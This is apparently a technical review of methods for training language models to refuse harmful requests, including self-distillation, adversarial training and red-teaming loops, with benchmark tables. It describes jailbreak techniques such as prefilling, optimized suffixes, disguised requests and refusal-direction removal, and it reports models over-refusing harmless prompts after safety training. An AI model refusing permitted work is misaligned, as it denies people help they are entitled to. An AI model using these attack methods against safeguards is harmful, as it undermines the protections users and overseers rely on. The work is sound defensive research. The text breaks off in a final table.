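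*ThinkSafe* has its own comparison with live methods, on Qwen3-0.6B. The error score is the same average as before, and lower is better.

| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Error score | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen traces | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| Frozen traces with a KL loss on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
| Live self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |

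The method in the second row still uses stored replies, but on harmless prompts it compares the student's full set of probabilities with the original model's. It matched live self-distillation on reasoning and beat it on safety in less than a tenth of the time. At least on this model, part of the advantage that Fu and colleagues attribute to live sampling might come from comparing full probabilities.

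Another difference is that *ThinkSafe* uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, while Fu and colleagues retrained all the weights. Training Qwen3-0.6B on its own frozen traces lowered its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 by 1 point in *ThinkSafe*'s experiment and by 13 in Fu and colleagues', where OPSA also lowered it by 12. Retraining all the weights may therefore have reduced reasoning ability more than using frozen traces did.

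### How good the guidance has to be

The student learns from the difference between its own probabilities and the guided copy's, so the method fails if the guidance barely changes the copy's behavior. Fu and colleagues estimate this before training with the teacher flip rate (TFR), where "teacher" means the guided copy:

$$\text{TFR}(c)=\frac{\text{harmful prompts answered unsafely without } c \text{ but safely with } c}{\text{all harmful prompts tested}}$$

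They had GPT-5.5 write 30 refusal instructions that varied in strength, length and wording, and measured the flip rate of each. They then trained each of three models separately with a weak, a medium and a strong instruction. On Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest had a flip rate of 11% and led to a composite safety score of 64%. The strongest, which also forbids partial or educational answers, had a flip rate of 78% and led to a score of 84%. On all three models, the instructions with higher flip rates led to fewer harmful replies. But the three instructions ranked in the same order each time, so another difference between them, such as how explicitly they rule out partial help, could also explain the result.

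Fu and colleagues' detailed results show more over-refusal with the strongest instruction than with the weakest, although the paper reports no corresponding increase. Refusals of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak rose from 0.3% to 23.5% on Qwen3-0.6B, from 0% to 19.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, and from 4.1% to 16.5% on R1-Distill-1.5B. The flip rate counts only harmful prompts, so choosing the instruction with the highest rate can also select for over-refusal.

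Even a good instruction loses its effect if the student has already written a long harmful opening. Liu and colleagues let the student start a reply, had the guided copy finish it, and measured how often the result was safe. This "teacher rescue rate" fell steeply as the student's part got longer. The copy has the same weights as the original student, so it probably has the same shallow alignment, which the instruction can only partly offset. Corrections late in a harmful reply may therefore teach the student to continue the harm.

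To avoid this, Liu and colleagues capped the length of the student's replies, choosing the longest of three limits at which the copy still rescued at least 75% of them. The cap rose from 128 tokens to 1,024 at step 50, once the student had become safer. On Qwen3-1.7B, the adaptive cap gave 86.1% safe replies, compared with 84.2% for a fixed cap of 128 tokens and 82.8% for one of 1,024.

Liu and colleagues got a larger improvement by ignoring most of the tokens. Fu and colleagues had argued that the KL loss concentrates on the decision to refuse, because the divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and on compliant openers such as "Sure". Liu and colleagues found that the loss was indeed concentrated, with about 8% of tokens accounting for over 80% of it, but 71% of those tokens had no bearing on safety. Many were punctuation or common words, where the instruction had changed only the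 copy's style. A model can thus pick up irrelevant differences in style even when its teacher is a copy of itself. Training only on tokens related to risk, intent or a turn towards refusal raised safe replies on Qwen3-1.7B from 83.5% to 89.2%, without a cap on length.

Updating the copy as the student improves might give better guidance. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with the current student every 100 steps, safe replies rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the reasoning score fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. They ran this test without their token filter or length cap, so it is unclear whether those would have prevented the loss.

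### Removing the disguise instead of adding an instruction

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto et al., May 2026) proposed a different kind of guidance for jailbreaks. On-policy consistency training (OPCT) pairs a plain harmful request $x$ with a disguised version $\tilde{x}$, such as the same request inside a fictional scenario. The student answers the disguised version, and the frozen copy scores the answer as if it were a response to the plain request. The copy would refuse the plain request, so its scores push the student to refuse the disguised one.

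OPCT scores only the tokens that the student actually sampled:

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde{x},y_{<t})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gave "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and the copy gave it 0.05, $\delta_t$ is about 2.77, and training makes the word less likely. The average of $\delta_t$ over the student's samples is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{copy})$, the direction of KL divergence that *PolicyAlign* uses.

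For comparison, Han and colleagues trained an SFT version in which the copy answers the plain request once and the student learns to give the same answer to the disguised one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* had already used this approach against jailbreaks. Both versions trained on 100 harmful behaviors from HarmBench.

SFT and OPCT performed almost equally well on stored jailbreaks for 100 other behaviors. Both methods cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B from 32% to 0%. On Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 38% to 4% with SFT and to 0% with OPCT. On OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 36% to 0% with SFT and to 1% with OPCT.

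A stronger test showed a difference between SFT and OPCT on the Qwen3 models. For each defended model, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker that rewrites its prompts after seeing the model's replies. The attacker trained on 15 of the held-out behaviors and then had up to 40 attempts at each of the others. They report that it succeeded on roughly 12% of these behaviors against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B after SFT, compared with 0% and 1% after OPCT. On gpt-oss-20b, the methods were about equal.

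Other parts of the paper give different figures for the SFT version. The abstract gives 87% as its average defense rate, but the introduction gives 87% as the share of behaviors the attacker broke. An appendix table lists success rates of 16.9% and 12.0% on the two Qwen models. All of these figures favor OPCT, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

On the Qwen models, OPCT also trained on many more replies than SFT. It sampled eight replies per prompt in each of 12 to 18 passes through the data, for a total of about 100 to 140 different replies to each prompt. SFT repeated one stored reply per prompt five or six times, at ten times the learning rate. Some of OPCT's advantage could come from this variety, which SFT could partly match with more stored replies. The attacker also learned from examples of the same role-play and scenario jailbreaks that the defenses had trained on. The result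 therefore supports generalization to new requests and wording, but gives little evidence about other kinds of attack.

Both methods reduced general ability. The table gives scores in percent on GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science questions), MATH-500 and IFEval (instruction following).

| Model | Training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
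| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | OPCT | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | OPCT | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | SFT | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OPCT | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

OPCT usually did less damage, but Qwen3-8B still lost 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 22 on MATH-500, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. The SFT version of gpt-oss-20b scored far below chance on GPQA-Diamond, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers. Han and colleagues report that it refused too much, which would also explain why the attacker never succeeded against it. The jailbreak training data contained only harmful requests, so neither method had harmless ones to counteract excessive refusal.

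OPCT also needs much more computing time than SFT. Training all three models took about 16 hours with OPCT and 0.3 hours with SFT, not counting the time to generate SFT's stored replies. OPCT takes longer because each step samples new replies and runs the copy over them. Han and colleagues did not compare OPCT with DPO or with reinforcement learning that rewards safe replies, so it is unclear whether either would have made better use of the extra time. OPCT can't teach a refusal that the copy doesn't already give. If the model complies with a request even without the disguise, the copy provides no useful correction, and developers would need an instruction like OPSA's or refusals from another source.

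## Adversarial training: searching for the inputs that break refusal

Self-distillation corrects the model on prompts that developers prepared in advance. Adversarial training adds a search for changes that make the current model comply. Developers train the model to refuse despite those changes, then repeat the search on the updated model. Lyu and colleagues' search for the worst position inside a reply has the same structure, but the methods below change the prompt or the model's internal state.

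### The objective

As before, $x$ is a harmful request, $r$ a refusal and $h$ a harmful response. If $\delta$ is a change to the input and $\Delta$ the set of changes allowed, the basic objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,r,h)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x+\delta^*)-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x+\delta^*)\big],\qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)$$

The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the change that makes the harmful response most likely. The outer step holds that change fixed and adjusts the weights to make the harmful response less likely (the "away" loss) and the refusal more likely (the "toward" loss).

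The search is on-policy in the sense that it uses the current weights, so it targets the model's current weaknesses. The harmful response is usually off-policy because it comes from a dataset and stays the same as the model changes.

The search may still make this off-policy text more useful. After a plain request, $h$ can be so unlikely that pushing it down causes squeezing. The changed input makes $h$ more likely, so the update has more probability to remove. Developers also don't have to train the model to write harmful text first, which Ren and Sutherland's remedy would require. But the search only looks for changes that lead to one particular text, so it can miss changes that lead the model to comply in its own words.

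### Searching over text, embeddings and hidden states

In 2024, *HarmBench* introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), the first version of adversarial refusal training that improved resistance to a range of attacks. R2D2 searches over actual text with the same algorithm that produces optimized suffixes. Each search took about 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves a few of them slightly before each update. Each prompt has a fixed target, the affirmative beginning of a harmful answer, and the model learns to give a fixed refusal instead. Training Mistral-7B this way took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Optimized suffixes then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

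R2D2's away loss, unlike the one above, is $-\log(1-\pi_\theta(h\mid x+\delta^*))$. If the target has probability $p$, the derivative of this loss with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p=0.01$, so the loss has little effect once the target is unlikely. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, couldn't get a model that was both robust and useful with this loss, even though it looks like sensible protection against squeezing. They used $\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x+\delta^*)$ with a cutoff instead.

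Their main change was to search over embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. An embedding can move slightly in any direction, whereas text can only change by whole tokens. The gradient gives the direction that raises the probability of $h$. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), takes ten steps along the gradient and limits how far each embedding can move. The result need not correspond to any real text. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that one adversarial example takes about 128 times less computation than in R2D2, and that the whole training takes 299 times less. The second figure assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2, four times as many as *HarmBench* reports, so it may be too high.

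CAT takes its harmful targets from *HarmBench* and always uses "Sorry, I can't do that" as the refusal. Later work has kept much of this setup. For example, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses the *HarmBench* training set as its safety data.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) moved the search from the model's inputs to its hidden states. Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes these states at several layers, but only at the prompt's token positions. For the training data, Mistral-7B wrote harmful requests, Zephyr-7B answered them, and Llama-2-7B-Chat was instructed to refuse them.

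Their experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct helps separate the effect of the harmful text from the effect of the search, because the baseline used the same toward and away losses without the search. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training | Prefilling | Rewriting by another model | Optimized suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Toward and away losses only | 13.5 | 14.3 | 3.9 |
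| With search over embeddings and hidden states | 6.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

The two losses alone, without any search, provided most of the protection against prefilling and suffixes. They made the model slightly worse against rewritten requests, where only adding the search improved on the original model. The search took about nine times as much computation, and the score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

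Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an untargeted search, which needs no harmful text because its only goal is to make the refusal less likely. It did about as well as the targeted search against some attacks and much worse against others, so the harmful text, which another model wrote, apparently helped guide the targeted search.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains on harmful text without searching for inputs that break refusal. The method, called circuit breakers, runs the model on this text and trains its internal states to move away from those of the original model, a step called representation rerouting. Another part of the loss preserves the states for refusals, and removing it made the model more robust but less capable. When a rerouted model starts a harmful answer, it tends to produce nonsense instead of a refusal. The training text was again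 off-policy. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports that most earlier defenses, including circuit breakers, CAT and LAT, used completions that fixed models had generated in advance.

The first tests of circuit breakers overestimated their robustness to attacks on embeddings. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) raised the attack's success rate to 100% with a few simple changes. The attack requires access to the model's internals, so the result is limited evidence about users who can only send text. But it shows that an attack success rate can be low because the search was weak, even if the defense is not strong.

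### Sampling the prompts that training missed

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods search well around each training prompt but start from too few prompts. A model trained this way can resist an elaborate optimized suffix but still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense, because the search didn't cover these ordinary rewordings.

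They express this as a gap between two averages of the worst-case loss. Training minimizes the empirical risk, which is the average over a fixed dataset, but safety in use depends on the population risk, which is the average over all prompts that naturally lead to harmful responses. A better inner search does little to close this gap if the dataset leaves out whole ways of asking for harmful content.

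Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), gets new prompts by working backwards from harmful responses. An ordinary language model is good at writing a response to a prompt but has no direct way of finding prompts for a given response. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a sequence, so it can hold the response fixed and fill in the prompt. The method then has four steps:

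1. For each harmful behavior in the *HarmBench* training set, take its fixed affirmative target and have LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, write 1,000 prompts for it.
2. Run the prompts on the model that is about to be trained and have a judge score the harm in its replies.
3. Keep the 16 most effective prompts for each behavior, 1,600 in total.
4. Apply continuous adversarial training to these prompts, with a KL loss on harmless conversations to preserve general ability.

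The harmful targets are still off-policy, but the prompts are partly matched to the model being trained. The prompts are selected once, before training, so only the search over embeddings adapts to the model as it changes.

Hu and colleagues prove that the diffusion model's prompts can stand in for natural ones if the two distributions are close enough. They measure the difference with total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If this distance averages at most $\varepsilon$ over harmful responses and the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

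$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ is the population risk and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two can differ by at most a tenth of the loss's full range. The theorem doesn't say how small $\varepsilon$ is for a real diffusion model. It also assumes ordinary samples, whereas DAT keeps only the 16 most effective of every 1,000. It is better understood as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

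The main test used 100 harmful behaviors from JailbreakBench, another public collection. "Random edits" are changes such as scrambled words and odd capitalization. "Repeated sampling" means sending the plain request 1,000 times. "Diffusion prompts" are up to 1,024 prompts from the same sampling method that produced the training data. MixAT is a 2025 method that combines searches over text and embeddings. Attack success rates are percentages, and an attack succeeds if any attempt works.

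| Model and training | Optimized suffix | Rewriting by another model | Random edits | Repeated sampling | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
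| Diffusion prompts, no search | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT was far ahead when a behavior counted as broken if any attack succeeded, but nearly all of its lead came from the diffusion prompts. On Llama, the other four attacks together broke 13% to 17% of behaviors with CAT and 8% to 18% with DAT, so the two may be equally good. On Qwen, the ranges were 14% to 34% for CAT and 5% to 8% for DAT, which is a real improvement, but MixAT did about as well. The tests also left out past-tense and translated requests, the failures that motivated the method.

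The success rates for diffusion prompts are higher than a typical prompt's would be because the attack makes so many attempts. If each prompt had an independent 0.2% chance of working, 1,024 prompts would break 87% of behaviors. But the random-edit attack also had 1,000 attempts and never succeeded against CAT on Llama, so the diffusion prompts did expose a weakness that random edits missed.

Most of the adversarially trained models also became much less willing to answer XSTest prompts. Circuit breakers appear to avoid this, but their training data included XSTest.

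Ablations on Llama test the explanation more directly. A model trained without the search over embeddings resisted diffusion prompts but had little protection against random edits, so the new prompts and the search covered different weaknesses. Increasing the number of prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%, with little change in compliance on XSTest. This result supports the argument about coverage, at least for prompts of the same kind.

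In the third, the team trained on either the 16 most effective or the 16 least effective prompts. At equal levels of compliance, the model trained on the most effective prompts resisted diffusion prompts for 78% of behaviors, compared with 39% for the model trained on the least effective. Training on a single effective prompt per behavior gave 46%, more than training on 16 ineffective ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that training needs prompts that are natural triggers for harmful text. But they selected prompts by whether they worked on the model about to be trained, so the result could equally show that training works best on a model's own weaknesses.

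Much of DAT's extra work comes before training, when developers have to generate and judge about 100,000 prompts to keep 1,600. After that, each update takes 20 search steps for Llama and 40 for Qwen.

### Resistance to one kind of search

One objection to adversarial training is that the model learns to resist little beyond the attack it trained against. R2D2, the clearest example, worked best against optimized suffixes, and *HarmBench* reports smaller improvements against attacks unlike the one in training, such as requests rewritten by another model. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model had learned the grammar of its training requests, most of which were commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but would answer a dangerous request that began with "Could you please".

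DAT's results fit the same pattern. Every earlier method in the table failed on at least 75% of behaviors under diffusion prompts, and the model trained only on diffusion prompts failed on 88% under random edits.

Some resistance does carry over, so the objection goes too far if it means that none does. CAT never trains on altered text, yet its models resist optimized suffixes and often resist rewritten requests. The search seems essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma without it, using a variant of CAT with a preference loss similar to DPO's, the model became no more robust. On Zephyr-7B, attacks in which another model rewrote the request succeeded 10% of the time against CAT and 40% against R2D2, although that test had only 40 requests. Searching over internal vectors thus seems to produce broader resistance than searching over suffixes, perhaps because many kinds of text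 have similar effects inside the model.

Resistance carries over less well to requests that start far from the training prompts. *HarmBench* suggests training against several different attacks, but MixAT combined two kinds of search and still failed on most behaviors under diffusion prompts. Another option is to train against an attacker that learns new strategies as the model improves.

### Training with the refusal signal removed

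Developers can also skip the search for attacks and simulate what many of them do inside the model. In a typical chat model, the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts differ along a refusal direction. The simplest estimate of this direction is the average state for harmful prompts minus the average state for harmless ones. Many jailbreaks weaken the signal along it. If $v$ is a hidden state and $\hat{u}$ the refusal direction scaled to length 1, removing the signal gives

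$$v' = v-\hat{u}\hat{u}^\top v$$

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Yang and colleagues made a model refuse by restoring this kind of signal, whereas the training described here removes the signal and teaches the model to refuse without it.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, remove one fixed direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Their method, DeepRefusal, combines this with recovery examples whose harmful openings have 20 to 25 tokens, taken from the stored data that circuit breakers used. Their ablations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct allow a comparison of the two parts, with attack success rates in percent:

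| Training | Prefilling | Request disguised as code | Optimized suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 82.7 | 58.8 | 62.0 |
| Harmful openings | 3.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Signal removed | 83.7 | 5.2 | 50.0 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Harmful openings protected the model only against prefilling, and removing the signal protected it only against disguised requests. Protecting it against suffixes required both. The result doesn't hold for every model, as code disguises still succeeded 73.5% of the time against Mistral-7B. Removing the signal more often also increased needless refusals, from 20.0% with openings alone to 28.5% when the signal was removed with probability 0.5 and 49.5% when it was always removed.

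Coalson and Hong argue that a model shouldn't depend on any single refusal direction. They call ordinary alignment "fail-open" because removing one direction is often enough to make the model comply. Their method, fail-closed alignment, runs in rounds. Each round finds a direction that the current model needs for refusing, removes it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse without them. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all these directions, then

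$$v'=v-QQ^\top v$$

The training data contains 5,000 harmful requests with refusals that the original model wrote, but no harmful responses. A KL loss on harmless prompts keeps the model's other answers close to the original ones.

After ten rounds on Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. When each round had removed only the newest direction, removing them all afterward raised the rate to 97%. Keeping the earlier directions removed therefore made the model learn new ways of refusing.

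The next table averages results over five models. The attack success rate covers six attacks that alter the prompt, and the last column counts forward and backward passes per update.

| Training | Attack success (%) | Compliance with harmless requests (%) | Passes of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | 11.1 | 77.8 | 1 |
| CAT | 4.5 | 70.5 | 11 |
| LAT | 2.1 | 77.6 | 11 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 76.9 | 1 |
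| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6 | 88.5 | about 2 |

The difference in attack success between fail-closed alignment and LAT could be due to chance. Fail-closed alignment's advantage in compliance is larger, but its models were trained on 200 XSTest prompts, and half of the compliance score comes from other XSTest prompts. Each update takes little compute, but the method repeats training for up to ten rounds. Most of the benefit came within the first six or seven.

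Coalson and Hong also compared the model's own refusals with stored data from elsewhere. On Gemma-2-2B, using the model's own refusals led to a 46.8% lower attack success rate and 5.6% higher compliance. Since the attack success rate was already close to 1%, it differed by only about one percentage point.

Prefilling is the harder test because the training contains no harmful openings. The attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, averaged over the five models and openings of 5 to 25 tokens. After training, it was at most 5.5% on both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B, so some models can learn to recover from harmful openings without seeing any in training. But prefilling still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B, and Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need explicit training against it.

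Xie and colleagues found almost the same failure on Llama-3-8B when they removed the signal without using harmful openings. In their tests, the versions of this model trained on harmful text all resisted prefilling, which succeeded 3.0% of the time after training with recovery examples, 0.6% with circuit breakers and 0.0% with LAT. Recovery examples use the harmful text as context, circuit breakers use it as a source of internal states, and LAT uses it as a response to make less likely. Other models had written at least some of this text. Training Llama-3-8B on harmful text it didn't write therefore seems to teach it something that training on refusals alone does not. The size of the benefit is less certain, because representation rerouting gave much weaker protection against prefilling in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

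## Red-teaming inside the training loop

DAT collected its prompts once, before training began. Red-teaming inside the training loop keeps collecting them, with people or another language model as the attacker. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes requests meant to make the current model fail.
2. The current model replies.
3. A judge, which may be a person or a classifier, labels the replies.
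4. Developers retrain the model on the results, often retrain the attacker too, and start again with the new versions.

The harmful replies are on-policy, because the model in training has just written them, so they show its own failures and not another author's.

The loop also eases the exploration problem, because it makes harmful replies common enough to learn from. If an attacker finds a rewording that elicits a harmful reply 30% of the time, about 94% of groups of eight sampled replies will contain at least one.

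### Build it, break it, fix it

An early version of the loop trained a classifier to detect offensive messages, rather than a chatbot. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They collected 1,000 such messages in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier after each round on everything collected so far. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

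The table gives F1 scores on new messages from each round. F1 is high only if the classifier catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms.

| Training messages | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 written freely | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Round 1 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

The zeros result from the design, since workers submitted only messages that had fooled the latest classifier. Freely written messages helped less and less as the rounds went on. The 32.1 comes from a classifier trained on one round and tested on messages that had all fooled its better-trained successor. The earlier classifier caught some of them, so those messages exploited weaknesses specific to the successor, which a dataset written in advance could hardly have targeted.

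Workers scored an average of 4.56 out of 5 against the first classifier, 2.56 against the second and 1.6 against the third. When they could reply within a conversation instead of writing a single message, their score rose to 2.89. The loop had made the classifier robust to single messages, but less robust to replies within a conversation.

### Replacing the human attackers

Hiring people to attack a model is expensive. According to *MART*, discussed below, Meta used more than 350 people over several months to red-team Llama 2-Chat. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead had DeepMind's Gopher write half a million questions for a chatbot based on Gopher. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. When they trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, it drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. They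 automated the search and the labeling but didn't retrain the chatbot.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained an attacker model and a target model over repeated rounds. It started with about 1,700 handwritten attack prompts and a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had little safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, then trained on the variations that succeeded. The target trained only on those of its own replies that two reward models rated as both safe and helpful. Its harmful replies were used only to improve the attacker.

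The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies according to the safety reward model.

| Test prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New handwritten attacks | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| The attacker's latest prompts | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

Round 1 brought 60% of the total improvement on the handwritten attacks, helped by some training replies that the model wrote under a safety instruction. The attacker kept up in round 2 and then fell behind. Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4, when the attacker no longer found enough failures to supply another round. Helpfulness on their own test prompts fell by 3% to 4% between the first and last rounds.

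### One model on both sides

Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, replaces separate rounds with continuous training (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*). A single model alternates between rewriting a seed request as the attacker and answering the rewritten request as the defender. It reasons privately before writing in both roles, and the classifier WildGuard labels the outcome for both.

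The underlying idea is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. If $\pi_A$ is the attacker, $\pi_D$ the defender, and $R$ a reward between −1 and 1 for how good the reply is, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(y\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's reply to every possible prompt then has a reward of at least zero, which they count as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns exactly zero. Since the defender could always refuse, its average reward at equilibrium can't be negative. The attacker would switch to any prompt that gave the defender less than this average, so no prompt can lead to a negative reward.

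This guarantee depends on a judge that is always right, an attacker that can write any prompt, and training that reaches equilibrium, which the paper acknowledges is hard to achieve. A defender that refused everything would also satisfy the guarantee, with a reward of zero on every prompt.

The rewards used in training differ from those in the proof. If $a$ is the reward for harmlessness and $b$ the reward for refusing or answering appropriately, the defender gets:

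| Request | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $a+b$ |
| Harmful | Harmless, but no refusal | $a-b$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-a-b$ |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | $a+b$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $a-b$ |

The attacker gets the opposite reward. Half of the 26,000 seed requests are harmless, and the attacker tries to make these look dangerous, so a defender that refuses everything loses $2b$ on each of them. Both roles also earn a reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer, and the attacker earns one for preserving the intent of the seed, so the game used in training isn't strictly zero-sum. The theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee anything about the trained models.

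Self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by the similarity of their sentence embeddings. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks from the attacker with a fixed defender, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

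The ablations on Qwen2.5-14B show how much the defender gained from training against an attacker that changed during training. "Fixed attacks" means reinforcement learning against a stored set of attacks. "Chat data" means 30,000 supervised examples with replies from the original model. All columns are percentages. The first two are attack success rates, the third is the share of harmless XSTest requests answered, and the last is the win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.

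| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench jailbreaks | XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 95.6 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 8.3 | 96.8 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 97.1 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks and chat data | 50.5 | 8.4 | 96.9 | 35.5 |
| Self-play and chat data (full method) | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.3 | 38.1 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8 | 3.1 | 94.7 | 37.7 |

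Self-play beat fixed attacks both with and without chat data. The quality of ordinary conversation fell sharply without chat data, but adding it reversed some of the safety improvement. The last row suggests that on this model the simplest version would have done about as well as the full method. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the version without private reasoning answered only 52.8% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

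When another model repeatedly rewrote the requests, the full method also cut their success rate from 21.8% to 10.8%. Attacks spread over a conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks.

### Separating the attacker from the defender

The strongest published results among the academic successors come from AdvGame, which Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta introduced in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025). They object to two features of Self-RedTeam. First, the attacker and defender share weights, which mixes their objectives, and a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is arguably already unsafe. Second, the zero-sum reward makes the attacker's job too easy, because the attacker wins whenever the defender writes gibberish.

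AdvGame therefore uses two models and gives the attacker a narrower goal, which is to get the other model to answer a harmful request or deflect a harmless one. The judge compares two replies instead of scoring each, and both models train on the resulting pairs with a form of DPO. The table gives Paulus and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. The last column is the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered.

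| Training | HarmBench jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | Rewriting by another model | Optimized suffix | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
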